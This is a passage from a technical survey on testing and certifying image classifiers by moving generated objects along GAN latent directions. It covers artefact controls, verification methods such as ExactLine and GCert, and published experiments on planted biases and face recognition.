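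Selecting only correctly classified images also affects the score. Accuracy on these images starts at 100%, so changing them can only lower it, and some were probably already close to being misclassified. Measuring how much of the 15-point drop comes from the dog's size requires a control with the same starting images.

### Controls for generator artefacts

For comparison, the tester moves the same codes by the same distance in a random direction. In BigGAN, this direction should lie in the same part of the code as the tested one, and at right angles to it. A random direction across all 140 numbers has, on average, only a seventh of its squared length in the first chunk of 20, so it would disturb the layout much less than a zoom does. Averaging over about ten random directions is best, because a single one might happen to enlarge or turn the object. Equal distances in the code can still produce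 unequal visible changes, so the report should include the average LPIPS distance for both moves.

Continuing the invented example, suppose all 360 images also keep their class after the random move, and the classifier is right on 342, or 95%. Its accuracy is then 10 points lower after the zoom than after a random move of the same length. Because both results come from the same images, the margin of error depends on the images the classifier gets right after one move but wrong after the other. If 45 are wrong only after the zoom and 9 only after the random move, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.9 points.

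An image warp changes the object by the same measured amount with ordinary image editing. To halve a dog's area, the tester has to shrink the whole picture to 71% of its width and height, which leaves a border. A reverse warp avoids the border. The tester crops the generated image with the small dog to 71% of its width and height, then enlarges the crop to full size. This returns the dog to its original size but keeps any distortions the generator introduced. If the classifier is right again, the dog's size probably caused the error, though the crop also removes some background.

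StyleGAN3 offers another way to control shifts and in-plane rotations. Its generator takes a rotation and two shifts as inputs separate from the latent code, written G(w; (r, tₓ, tᵧ)) in *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022), so the tester can turn or shift the picture without changing the code.

**A there-and-back walk.** *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* introduces a test called latent editing consistency. It inverts a photograph, moves the code, generates an image, inverts that image, and moves the new code back by the same amount. With a perfect encoder E, the final code would equal the first one, so the score is the average distance between them:

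‖E(x) − [E(G(E(x) + αv)) − αv]‖.

The second inversion is essential because, on a straight walk, adding αv and then subtracting it gives the original code. Without that inversion, the classifier would receive the original image again.

As a control, the tester can generate an image from the final code and classify it. The object should be back at its original size and position, but the image has been through the generator and encoder an extra time. If the classifier fails, the cause is probably a loss of detail or an artefact. This control works only where inversion works well, so it is more useful for faces and cars than for ImageNet.

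| Where the errors occur | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Latent move and image warp, but few in the other controls | The object's size, position or angle |
| Latent move and random direction | General artefacts, or other properties that change in both |
| Latent move only | The redrawn background, or a side effect of this direction |
| Image warp only | The border, blurring or lost content |
| There-and-back walk | Poor inversion or generator artefacts |

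### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| The object barely moves | Accuracy stays flat, and so does the measured size or position |
| The baseline comes from photographs | Accuracy has already dropped at a shift of zero |
| StyleGAN's random noise is not held fixed | Predictions change between two copies of the unmoved image |
| The label check removes the hardest images | Accuracy rises at large shifts while the number of valid images falls |
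| Steps from one walk count as independent images | A repeat with new codes falls outside the margin of error |
| The report presents a search's success rate as an error rate | The "error rate" is far higher than in a sweep over the same range |
| The search is too weak | A few random tries find more errors |
| Opposite directions share one average | Separate plots show a drop for zooming out and none for zooming in |

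Comparisons between classifiers can be misleading when each classifier is scored only on the starting images it got right. A weak classifier gets only the easy images right, so its test is easier. The tester should use the images that every classifier got right, and also report each classifier's accuracy on the full set.

Retesting after retraining is unreliable if both use the same generator. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' search from finding errors, because their generator stayed fixed. The same training did not stop a method that trains the generator against the classifier. A better score may therefore mean only that the classifier has adapted to one generator's images. A retest should use new latent codes and, if possible, a different generator or real photographs.

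## Proving a result for every point on a path

A sweep tests the classifier at a limited number of steps, and the classifier can fail between two of them. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) found behavior that sampling had missed in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. They varied the distance of an oncoming plane. In one range of distances, the network's advice was "weak left" at every sampled point, but an exact calculation found a band inside that range where the advice was "strong left".

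The ExactLine method works on any straight line through the input space of a suitable network. To use it on a latent walk, the tester treats the generator and the classifier as one network, which takes the step size α and outputs the class scores. If the correct class has the highest score at every α from 0 to some limit, this proves that the prediction is constant on that part of the walk.

### A segment through a tiny network

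Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output max(x, 0). They leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A ReLU's graph is two straight lines that meet at zero, so the graph of a network of ReLUs is also made of straight pieces.

Suppose a generator draws a picture of two pixels, and increasing α from 0 to 3 moves a bright object from the left pixel to the right one:

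left = ReLU(2 − α), right = ReLU(α − 1).

The classifier recognises the object only if one pixel is clearly brighter than the other. It outputs "object" when this margin is positive:

margin = ReLU(left − right) + ReLU(right − left) − 0.5.

The generator's two units switch on or off at α = 1 and α = 2, which splits the segment into three pieces. The classifier's units switch where the pixels are equally bright. Between α = 1 and α = 2, left − right falls linearly from 1 to −1, so it reaches zero halfway, at α = 1.5. The other two pieces have no splits, which leaves four pieces with five end points. In general, if a unit's input goes from a to b along a piece and changes sign, the split comes a fraction a/(a − b) of the way along.

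| α | Left pixel | Right pixel | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The margin changes linearly on each piece, so its lowest value is at one of the ends. If the margin is positive at both ends, the classifier is correct on the whole piece, as it is from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. Between 1 and 1.5 the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5, crossing zero at 1.25, and it becomes positive again at 1.75. The classifier fails between 1.25 and 1.75, and testing only at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would have missed this.

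A classifier with 1,000 classes needs 999 margins at each end point, one for each rival class, but the reasoning is the same.

### From the tiny network to real ones

ExactLine goes through the network one layer at a time and splits each piece of the line wherever a unit in the next layer switches. The number of pieces could grow very quickly with depth, up to the order of d to the power l for l ReLU layers of d units each. But Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most units never switch along a given line, and the calculation often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units. ExactLine also handles convolutions, batch normalisation and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window.

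The generators most often used for latent walks don't fit this description. BigGAN contains an attention layer that multiplies features by each other, and it ends with a tanh function, which has no straight segments. The later chunks of its latent code also set gains that multiply the features. Moving only within the first chunk keeps those gains fixed, but the attention layer and the tanh still bend the path. In StyleGAN, every style depends on w and multiplies the features, so a move in w bends the path at every layer it reaches. Neither generator's path can be split exactly into straight pieces without changing the generator or approximating some of its layers.

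### Exact and probabilistic guarantees

Even a ReLU generator can create too many straight segments. When an object moves across a picture, the image follows a curved path through pixel space, and the generator has to approximate that curve with short straight segments.

Many verifiers avoid this by enclosing all the images in one simple convex shape and checking the shape. A convex shape that contains two images also contains their average. With a turning head, the average is a blend of a face looking left and a face looking right. In the example, the end images (2, 0) and (0, 2) average to (1, 1), which has a margin of −0.5 but is never produced by the generator. The enclosure would fail the check even if the classifier were right on every image the generator produces.

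Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, combine the two approaches. Their verifier, ApproxLine, keeps the longer segments exact and replaces runs of short neighbouring ones with boxes, which record only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, published a later version under the name GenProve. It offers two kinds of guarantee:

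- A deterministic guarantee means that the output stays correct at every point of the segment.
- A probabilistic guarantee gives a lower and an upper limit for the share of the segment on which the output is correct. The word refers to picking a point at random. The limits themselves are certain.

In the two-pixel example, a box around the images from α = 1 to α = 2 lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1. The margin could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5, so this third of the path stays undecided. The verifier proves the other two thirds correct, so the share of the path classified correctly is between 67% and 100%. Keeping the segments exact gives the true figure, 83%. Boxes save memory but widen the limits on this share, so the verifier has to choose which segments to replace with boxes.

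Mirman and colleagues tested this on faces of 64 × 64 pixels. Their generator, the decoder of an autoencoder, had 74,128 neurons. The classifier they tested had 24,676 neurons and detected 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, they bounded the average share of the path on which an attribute stayed the same. The upper and lower bounds were less than 0.002 apart, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card, and a convex method failed to prove anything.

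Random sampling often failed to reach the same precision within a minute, but the target was strict. At the required 99.99% confidence, estimating a share near 90% with limits 0.002 apart takes about 1.4 million samples, while limits 0.02 apart take about 14,000. Sampling is usually enough for a tester who only wants to know how often a classifier fails, but a proof is more useful for checking whether it ever fails.

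The team also tested a change of pose. They encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then decoded the points in between to obtain intermediate head angles. None of the 40 attributes describes pose, so ideally none should change. Even with the worst of four autoencoders, the team proved that 32 attributes stayed constant over the whole turn. Because the proof covers only one face, it shows that the method works but is poor evidence about the detector in general.

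### GCert and named changes

The path between two encodings has no name, and the face in the middle may differ in more than its angle. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, start from the change they want to certify. Their framework, GCert, expresses each change as a latent direction v, so the images to check are

G(z + αv), for every α from 0 to a chosen limit.

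GCert covers geometric changes, weather effects, artistic styles and changes to a face, such as opening or closing the eyes. Earlier verifiers for geometric changes, such as DeepG, need a formula for where each pixel goes, which exists for a rotation but not for fog. GCert uses a generator to produce the images, so a rotation and a change of weather are both straight segments in its latent space, and the same verifier can check either.

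For this to work, the latent space needs two properties, which Yuan and colleagues call independence and continuity.

Independence means that moving along v changes only the intended property. Most of the BigGAN zooms that Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues compared also moved the dog sideways. A certificate for one of those directions would be valid, but it would cover zoom and shift together. If the proof failed, the tester could not tell whether the zoom or the shift was responsible.

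Continuity here means that a gradual move in the code produces a gradual change in the picture. This is stronger than mathematical continuity, which every ReLU generator has and which still allows abrupt changes. If a dog turned from front view to side view within a hundredth of the segment, the verifier would still check every point, but nearly all of them would show one of the two end views, so the certificate would give little information about the angles in between.

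When both properties hold, a single segment represents the whole change precisely, so the verifier has only a one-dimensional problem to solve. GCert can pass the segment to a complete verifier, which proves or disproves the result in every case; an incomplete one, which sometimes fails to prove a true result; or a quantitative one, which bounds the share of the segment on which the prediction holds. Yuan and colleagues report complete certification with a moderate amount of computation, including for driving scenes.

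Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, object that a generator needs substantial training data for every kind of change, which limits its practical use. Flat rotation doesn't require a generator, because a certificate can cover the warp itself. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, certified a classifier on ImageNet photographs against every rotation up to 30 degrees either way, with 30.4% certified accuracy. Their guarantee is statistical, but it starts from real photographs. GCert is more useful for changes that a formula can't produce, such as rotation in depth.

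*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) builds the classifier around the generator from the start. The two networks share a latent space, and training is meant to produce a classifier whose behaviour can be certified in that space. The experiments cover chest X-rays, faces, towers and some ImageNet classes. The method suits developers still designing a classifier, but not testers who receive a finished one.

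### What exactly is proved

A complete certificate for a latent walk establishes this statement:

f(G(z + αv)) = c for every α from 0 to the limit.

Each proof holds for one classifier, one generator, one starting code and one direction. An image of another dog would need its own proof, and the guarantee doesn't cover codes even slightly off the line. The calculation also treats pixel values as exact numbers. Saving an image as an ordinary file rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which could change the classifier's answer if its margin is very small.

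The proof covers only the generator's images, so it does not show that the classifier would be right on photographs of a real dog as it turned. If the generator draws fur that stays behind when the dog moves, the proof applies to images of dogs with misplaced fur. A faulty walk can also make the proof easier. The BigGAN walk that failed to rotate a pizza would probably be easy to certify, because a classifier rarely changes its answer when the picture hardly changes.

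According to Mirman and colleagues, the calculation verifies the classifier if the tester trusts the generator, and verifies the generator if the tester trusts the classifier. If the tester trusts neither, it shows only that the two are consistent with each other.

A constant prediction is also wrong wherever the true label changes. A digit classifier that outputs "6" throughout a half-turn of a 6 would receive a perfect certificate, although the last image shows a 9. Mirman and colleagues found a less obvious case when they added a moustache to a face. The "no beard" output stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. These bounds are extremely tight, but whether the changed output on the rest of the path is an error depends on whether a face with a thick moustache still counts as beardless.

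Checking the label along a whole path is harder than checking the prediction. People can judge only some of the images, so even if a proof shows that the prediction is constant along the whole path, the evidence that it is correct comes only from a sample.

### The sizes that verification reaches now

Recent work lets verifiers handle more kinds of generator. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), earlier methods assumed that the generator was piecewise linear, but most image generators end in a curved function such as a sigmoid or tanh. The thesis's method encloses the curve between simpler bounds and tightens them where the proof fails. This removes one obstacle to verifying BigGAN, but not the one posed by its attention layer.

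The networks verified in control systems are still small. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) replaces a car's camera with a GAN that takes the car's state and a latent code of 10 numbers. The GAN's pictures are greyscale and only 8 × 16 pixels, while an ordinary ImageNet input has over 1,000 times as many values. Even with pictures this small, the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate the GAN, because verifying the original would have taken much more computation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) leaves out the latent code, so each state has only one picture, and tests the method on a braking system and three simple control tasks. These proofs are much harder than a proof for one pass along a segment, because they have to account for how the controller's actions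 change what the camera sees next.

The larger models in recent work avoid the generator altogether. Yang, Montague and colleagues certify CLIP by moving an image's embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP computes for it. Two text prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane, and the embedding turns through an angle φ within it. CLIP's margin between any two classes is then

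A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are constants for that image and pair of classes. Solving for zero gives every angle at which the prediction can change. For one picture of a gyoza, the prediction held for 77% of the path and then became "samosa". The size of CLIP's image encoder hardly matters, because it runs only once.

The result is exact for embeddings, but those in the middle of the path may not correspond to any photograph. To check this, the researchers fitted reference paths to sequences of real photographs and compared the share of each path on which the prediction held. For changes of viewpoint, the shares differed by an average of 8 percentage points for cars and 27 for aircraft. CLIP had ordered the photographs, so the comparison is not fully independent. The gap for aircraft is too large for the certificate to replace a test with real changes of viewpoint.

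Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, use noise instead of a path. For each image they find its 500 nearest neighbours in the data, measure the directions in which these vary, and add more noise along those directions. The certified prediction is the one that wins a majority over the noisy copies. If p is a lower limit on the winner's share and σ sets the amount of noise, the prediction is guaranteed up to a distance of

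r = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and the distance is measured relative to how much the neighbours vary. With the 100 noisy copies they used, a unanimous result gives p = 0.933 and r = 1.5σ, at 99.9% confidence.

On 100 photographs of faces, a ResNet-18 that detects smiles had a certified accuracy of 92% with the new method at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% with ordinary noise. This comparison favors the new method, because ordinary noise with the same σ changes the pixels far more. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the classifier. It can cover many small natural variations at once, but because its directions aren't labeled, it can't certify that the prediction stays the same under a particular zoom or turn.

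## What latent tests have shown about classifiers

Researchers have used generators to test ImageNet classifiers, digit classifiers, face recognition systems and a car detector. In most of these experiments, the object's size, position or pose changed only along with many other properties, so the results are indirect evidence about the effect of any one property. Most of the classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

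### Changes inside BigGAN's layers

In their 2020 paper, Dunn and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers. Two were an ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary EfficientNet-B4, which were 76% and 85% accurate on photographs. The other two were the noise-trained ResNet-50s that the group used again in 2021, with accuracies of 58% and 55%.

Besides the latent code, Dunn and colleagues changed the values that BigGAN's layers pass to one another. If gᵢ is the i-th layer and a is its input, the altered layer computes

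g′ᵢ(a) = gᵢ(a) + pᵢ ⊙ σᵢ.

pᵢ contains one number for each neuron in the layer's output, σᵢ contains each neuron's usual standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The scaling is needed because a change of 0.5 is small for a neuron that varies between −1 and 1 but very large for one that varies between −0.1 and 0.1. The size of the whole change is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in p.

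The search for a failure has four steps:

1. Generate an image that the classifier gets right, and pick a wrong class at random as the target.
2. Follow the gradient towards values of p that make the classifier output the target, keeping the size of p below a limit.
3. Start the limit at 1. After every step, multiply it by 1.03 and add 0.1.
4. Stop when the classifier outputs the target, and record the size of p.

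A search typically took about 100 steps and a minute on one graphics processor. The test is demanding because the search has to make the classifier give a randomly chosen label. If it starts from a Pomeranian and the target is "red king crab", an answer of "Samoyed" doesn't count as a success. Smaller changes would often be enough to cause some other error.

Dunn and colleagues ran the search on all 18 layers together, then on the first, middle and last six separately. Each average below covers roughly 95 to 160 images, and human judges had accepted the starting version of each one. A larger average means the classifier withstood a larger change.

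| Classifier | All layers | First six | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 trained on L2 noise | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50 trained on L∞ noise | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Values can be compared only within a column, because the groups of layers contain different numbers of neurons. In the first six layers, which control coarse features, changes about a third as large as those needed for the other classifiers fooled the noise-trained ones. In the last six, which control fine detail, the order reversed, and the noise-trained classifiers withstood by far the largest changes.

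The paper's discussion contradicts this last result, since it describes the noise-trained classifiers' values for the last six layers as lower. That must be a slip, because the paper goes on to conclude that noise training helps against fine changes, which fits only the higher values in the table. The group's two papers also give different training radii for the L2-trained classifier, 0.3 in the 2020 paper and 3 in the 2021 paper, yet both report about 35% accuracy under attack. The larger figure is more plausible, because it is the usual cap for ImageNet and a classifier that dropped from 58% to 35% under changes of only 0.3 would hardly count as resistant.

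The first six layers affect size, position and pose, along with all other coarse features of the image. When the search could use every layer, it got a volcano classified as a goldfish partly by darkening the sky, starting an eruption and adding a rocky outcrop. The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers were sensitive to coarse changes, but not how much of that sensitivity was to movement.

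### Does training against pixel noise make coarse changes worse?

Dunn and colleagues attribute the reversal to the features each classifier relies on. Ordinary classifiers depend mostly on fine features such as texture. Training against pixel noise makes these unreliable, so the classifier has to depend on coarse features instead, and some of those may be fragile too. For example, a background colour can predict the object well throughout training but not afterwards.

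The noise-trained classifiers' lower accuracy on photographs can't explain the whole pattern. If it were the only cause, they would do worse in the last six layers as well. EfficientNet is also 9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it withstood only slightly larger coarse changes.

The search method could explain part of the gap. The limit on p's size grows with every step, so a search that takes more steps ends with a larger recorded change. If p stays at the limit throughout, a size of 33 corresponds to 72 steps and a size of 89 to 104 steps. Noise training may make a classifier's gradient easier to follow, which would shorten the search and reduce the recorded change even if the classifier were no more fragile.

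For three of the four classifiers in the table, the average change is larger when the search covers all layers than when it covers only the middle six. The search over all layers could have changed only the middle six in the same way, so it evidently missed smaller changes that would have worked.

Random changes avoid the problem because they don't use a gradient. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) applied them to CIFAR-10 in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*. They used a normalizing flow, a generator that can be run exactly in reverse, so every photograph has a code that reproduces it perfectly. Under random changes to the code, an ordinary ResNet-18 lost 4.8% of its accuracy and one trained with noise lost 9.4%. Under worst-case changes, they lost 38.2% and 57.3%, respectively.

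This supports the finding that noise training can make a classifier more sensitive to changes made through a generator. It doesn't test the explanation, because the flow's changes mix coarse and fine features.

On handwritten digits, Dunn and colleagues found that noise training made no difference to how classifiers handled coarse changes. They suggest that coarse and fine changes differ little in such small, simple images. When Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted images directly, noise training did harm on digits but helped slightly on CIFAR-10. Noise training therefore does not seem to protect classifiers reliably when an object moves or turns, and whether it does harm probably depends on the dataset.

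### Eight faults planted on purpose

When a test finds an error in an ordinary classifier, the cause is uncertain. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues avoided this problem by giving classifiers known faults. For each fault, they retrained a classifier on several hundred ImageNet photographs chosen so that an irrelevant feature separated two classes. They trained one classifier on castles under cloudy skies and palaces under clear skies. Tests on separate photographs confirmed that the classifier had acquired the bias.

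The team then generated 200 failing tests per classifier, 100 in each direction, by changing only the first six layers of BigGAN. A test counted as detecting the fault if the relevant feature had visibly changed in the direction that would reveal it, for example if the sky above a palace had clouded over and the classifier now labelled the image "castle". Dunn and colleagues judged this themselves.

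| Class A and its planted cue | Class B and its planted cue | Detected, A to B | Detected, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | Husky, grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle on right | Cup, handle on left | 15% | 16% |
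| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |

The faults closest to position and rotation are the side of the cup's handle and the slope of the screwdriver. Their four detection rates average 15%, compared with 54% for the other six faults. Two faults are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that an open-ended search may miss problems with pose.

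Dunn and colleagues suggest that rates may be low because the classifier learned a different shortcut from the one they intended, or because BigGAN is bad at making the change. They suspect BigGAN is the problem for the lemons, because it probably rarely generates lemons surrounded by leaves. The same could apply to cups if moving the handle to the other side requires BigGAN to redraw the whole cup.

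The table also has no baseline rate from a classifier without the fault. Handles might switch sides in a few percent of tests even on a classifier that ignores them, which matters for rates as low as 9% or 15%, though hardly for 94%.

The paper gives existing methods a detection rate of zero, which underrates image warps. Mirroring a photograph of a mug moves the handle to the other side, and rotating a photograph of a screwdriver changes its slope, so these warps would immediately reveal both faults. The generator's advantage is that it doesn't require anyone to suspect the handle beforehand. Once someone suspects it, warping labelled photographs is the better test.

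The search also produced at least 200 failing tests for every pair of classes on the unmodified EfficientNet-B4. These failures didn't point to any simple cause, such as the weather. Dunn and colleagues think that classifiers mostly use features that people have no names for. If so, testing only named changes would miss many of their faults.

### Head pose in face recognition

The closest test to rotation along a named direction comes from face recognition. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues moved StyleGAN faces along five directions: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. A face recognition model fails if it matches the altered face to a different person.

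The team looked at many generated faces and chose, by eye, how far each direction could go before the face seemed to belong to somebody else. The limits were 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. If δᵢ is the movement along direction i and εᵢ is its limit, every altered face has to satisfy

(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1.

A face whose change in pose reaches the limit therefore can't change in any other way, while one whose change in pose is half the limit has three quarters of the total left for other changes.

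The test set was 5,000 faces from a collection of 100,000 generated people. A gradient search within the limits reduced accuracy to 84.9% for ArcFace, and to 76.9% and 71.0% for two versions of FaceNet trained on different photographs.

To find out which changes mattered most, Pérez and colleagues ranked the directions by how much of the allowance the successful attacks used on each. Eyeglasses came first for all three models. Pose came second for ArcFace and third, behind age, for both versions of FaceNet. For FaceNet, however, the difference between pose and gender was not statistically significant.

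So head pose contributed to the failures, at least for ArcFace. The study reports no accuracy for pose alone, and its limit of 0.5 is a distance in latent space, so the results can't be converted into degrees. The ranking also depends on limits that the team set by eye. A higher limit for pose would have allowed larger turns and could have raised its rank.

When the collection grew from 5,000 people to a million, accuracy under attack fell from about 85% to about 70%, because the model had more people to confuse each face with. For the same reason, a zoom test on ten classes will tend to show higher accuracy than one on a thousand.

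The results also depend on the choice of search. A second method, designed to find the smallest change that causes an error, eventually fooled the models on all 5,000 faces. But only 3, 10 and 13 of these errors lay within the limits for the three models, compared with roughly 750, 1,150 and 1,450 from the first search, partly because the second method tried only ten target identities per face. A tester who used only the second method would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly robust.

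Pérez and colleagues also tried to certify the models by averaging over many noisy copies of each face. They could certify few faces over the whole permitted region, and they conclude from this that stronger attacks would fool the models. But failing to certify a face doesn't show that an error exists.

### Letting the classifier choose the direction

A tester can also start from the classifier and look for the generator controls that lower its score most. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed did this for handwritten digits in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*. They blurred and added noise to half of the MNIST images, then trained both StyleGAN2 and a small classifier on the result. The classifier was 97% accurate.

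One test measured how quickly the score of the correct digit fell as each of StyleGAN2's style channels was changed, averaged over many images. Of the ten most influential channels, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. None zoomed, shifted or rotated the digit. This is weak evidence that the classifier could cope with movement, because MNIST digits are centred and scaled to a standard size, so the generator had little movement to learn from.

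Le Coz and colleagues then started from the average image of each digit and moved one channel at a time until the classifier's probability for that digit fell to 0.5. Starting from a 4 mostly produced noisy or deformed 4s, which are fair tests, but starting from a 3 produced digits that had turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so the change in the classifier's answer was correct. Directions chosen to lower the score often change the class, so the label check matters even more here than on a zoom walk.

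Detect, the tool that Chen and colleagues presented in January 2026, tries to separate these two cases automatically. It works in five steps:

1. Generate an image and estimate how strongly each style channel affects the classifier's raw score for the class.
2. Keep the most influential channels, up to 15 in each coarse or middle layer and five in each fine one.
3. Move each of these by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the score, and record the channels that lower it by at least 40%.
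4. Show a vision-language model the original image, the altered image and a map of the differences, and ask whether the feature that defines the class has changed. A majority vote over several images decides for each channel.
5. If the feature is irrelevant, report that the classifier depends on it wrongly. If it is relevant, search for the smallest change that flips the prediction and give the new image a new label.

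The 40% rule is stricter than counting errors, because a raw score that falls from 5 to 3 breaks it even if the prediction stays correct. Detect's failure count therefore isn't comparable with an error rate.

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that detect eyeglasses. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on the task was 99.7% accurate, and SWAG, a vision transformer with only its last part trained on the task, was 99.2% accurate. Of the channels that influenced ResNet-50's predictions, 65% were relevant to eyeglasses, compared with 41% for SWAG. The irrelevant features included eyebrow height and clothing for ResNet-50, and face width and lighting for SWAG.

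The percentages are inexact because a channel can count as both relevant and irrelevant. For SWAG, the 39 relevant and 56 irrelevant channels add up to 95, but the analysis covered only 60, so at least 35 must be in both groups. The difference between the classifiers is even larger when counting individual images, with 79% relevant for ResNet-50 and 33% for SWAG. The comparison therefore supports the claim that two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different things.

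Detect is also faster than Mimicry, which mixes the codes of two classes. On eyeglasses, Detect took 1.3 seconds per test and Mimicry took 97. On a car detector, however, Mimicry got closer to the point where the prediction changes, and the two were about equal on dog breeds. The paper suggests that the car detector needed coarser changes than a single channel can make. For the same reason, Detect is a poor tool for testing zoom and position, which usually involve many channels at once. None of the leading irrelevant features it reports is the object's size, position or angle.

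### "Geometric" changes that are random noise

In one test in *Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues added random noise to the latent code. They called the result a geometric perturbation because the code moves through the geometry of the latent space. They did not deliberately move, enlarge or turn anything, though an object may shift or grow as a side effect, along with everything else in the image.

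The study compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to predict the class. The table shows how often each model's prediction changed on generated images of birds from a set of 200 species.

| Limit on the noise | Ordinary classifier | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
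| 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |

The concept model was less stable at every level, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On a second dataset with ten very different classes, both models' predictions almost never changed.

These figures measure how often predictions changed, not how often they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues used only images on which the two models agreed, and they took the shared prediction as the reference label. If the noise turned one species of bird into another, a correct new answer would count as a change.

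The 27% figure for the smallest noise is also surprisingly high. A StyleGAN code usually has 512 numbers and a length of about 22.6, so a move of 0.05 is only about 0.2% of that length and should hardly change the picture. Perhaps the limit applied to each number separately, or the random noise that StyleGAN adds at each layer differed between the two images. Or perhaps many of the generated birds didn't clearly belong to any species.

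The two datasets used different generators, so comparing them directly shows little about the effect of the classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the ten-class dataset and added either five or ten classes. Predictions changed more often when the new classes resembled the old ones. A tester who compares the failure points of two object classes should expect the same effect. A classifier may fail earlier on a Labrador than on a fire engine simply because ImageNet contains many other dogs.

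### No published sweep of zoom, position or rotation

A direct test would move objects along a calibrated zoom, shift or rotation direction and report a classifier's accuracy at each measured size, position or angle. A limited search found no study that does this with a GAN. *CNS-Bench* applies gradual changes with a diffusion model instead.

The groups that built the latent directions had most of what they needed to test classifiers. Jahanian and colleagues measured how far objects moved but didn't test a classifier on the edited images. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues used a detector to evaluate object sizes and positions in three million images, 30,000 from each of 100 classes. Running a classifier on the same images would have added little work.

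Voynov and Babenko swept a vertical shift and a zoom in BigGAN and recorded the FID at each step, using 50,000 images.

| Step | FID, vertical shift | FID, zoom |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 40.3 | 21.6 |
| −6 | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| −3 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| 0 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| 12 | 44.2 | 17.9 |

Both walks stay realistic enough up to a step of 6 in either direction if the limit is an FID of about 15.3, which is 1.5 times the starting value.

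Without published sweeps, a tester has no reference values. If a classifier's accuracy falls to 85% when dogs shrink to half their area, the tester can't tell whether that is good or bad for a classifier of its kind. The practical solution is to compare several classifiers on the same images, including an old and well-studied one such as ResNet-50.

Recent models would also be worth testing, because even the 2026 studies mostly used older designs. Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, which dates from 2015. Chen and colleagues tested it too, along with SWAG and the car detector YOLOv8. None of these results shows how a current vision-language model responds when an object moves along a latent direction.

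### Whether training on latent variations helps

An obvious remedy for a classifier that fails on generated images is to train it on more of them. The best evidence on this remedy comes from Yüksel and colleagues, who used a normalizing flow. During training, they encoded each photograph, changed its code slightly and gave the classifier the decoded image with the original label. They either chose the change at random or used a three-step gradient search to look for the one that was hardest for the classifier at that point in training.

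The table shows accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs after training a ResNet-18 on 5% of the training set or on all of it.

| Training method | 5% of the photographs | All photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips and similar edits | 64.1% | 95.2% |
| Cutout (hides a square of the image) | 66.8% | 96.0% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 73.4% | 95.9% |
| Older latent method with an inexact encoder | 58.9% | 94.2% |
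| Random latent changes | 70.1% | 96.3% |
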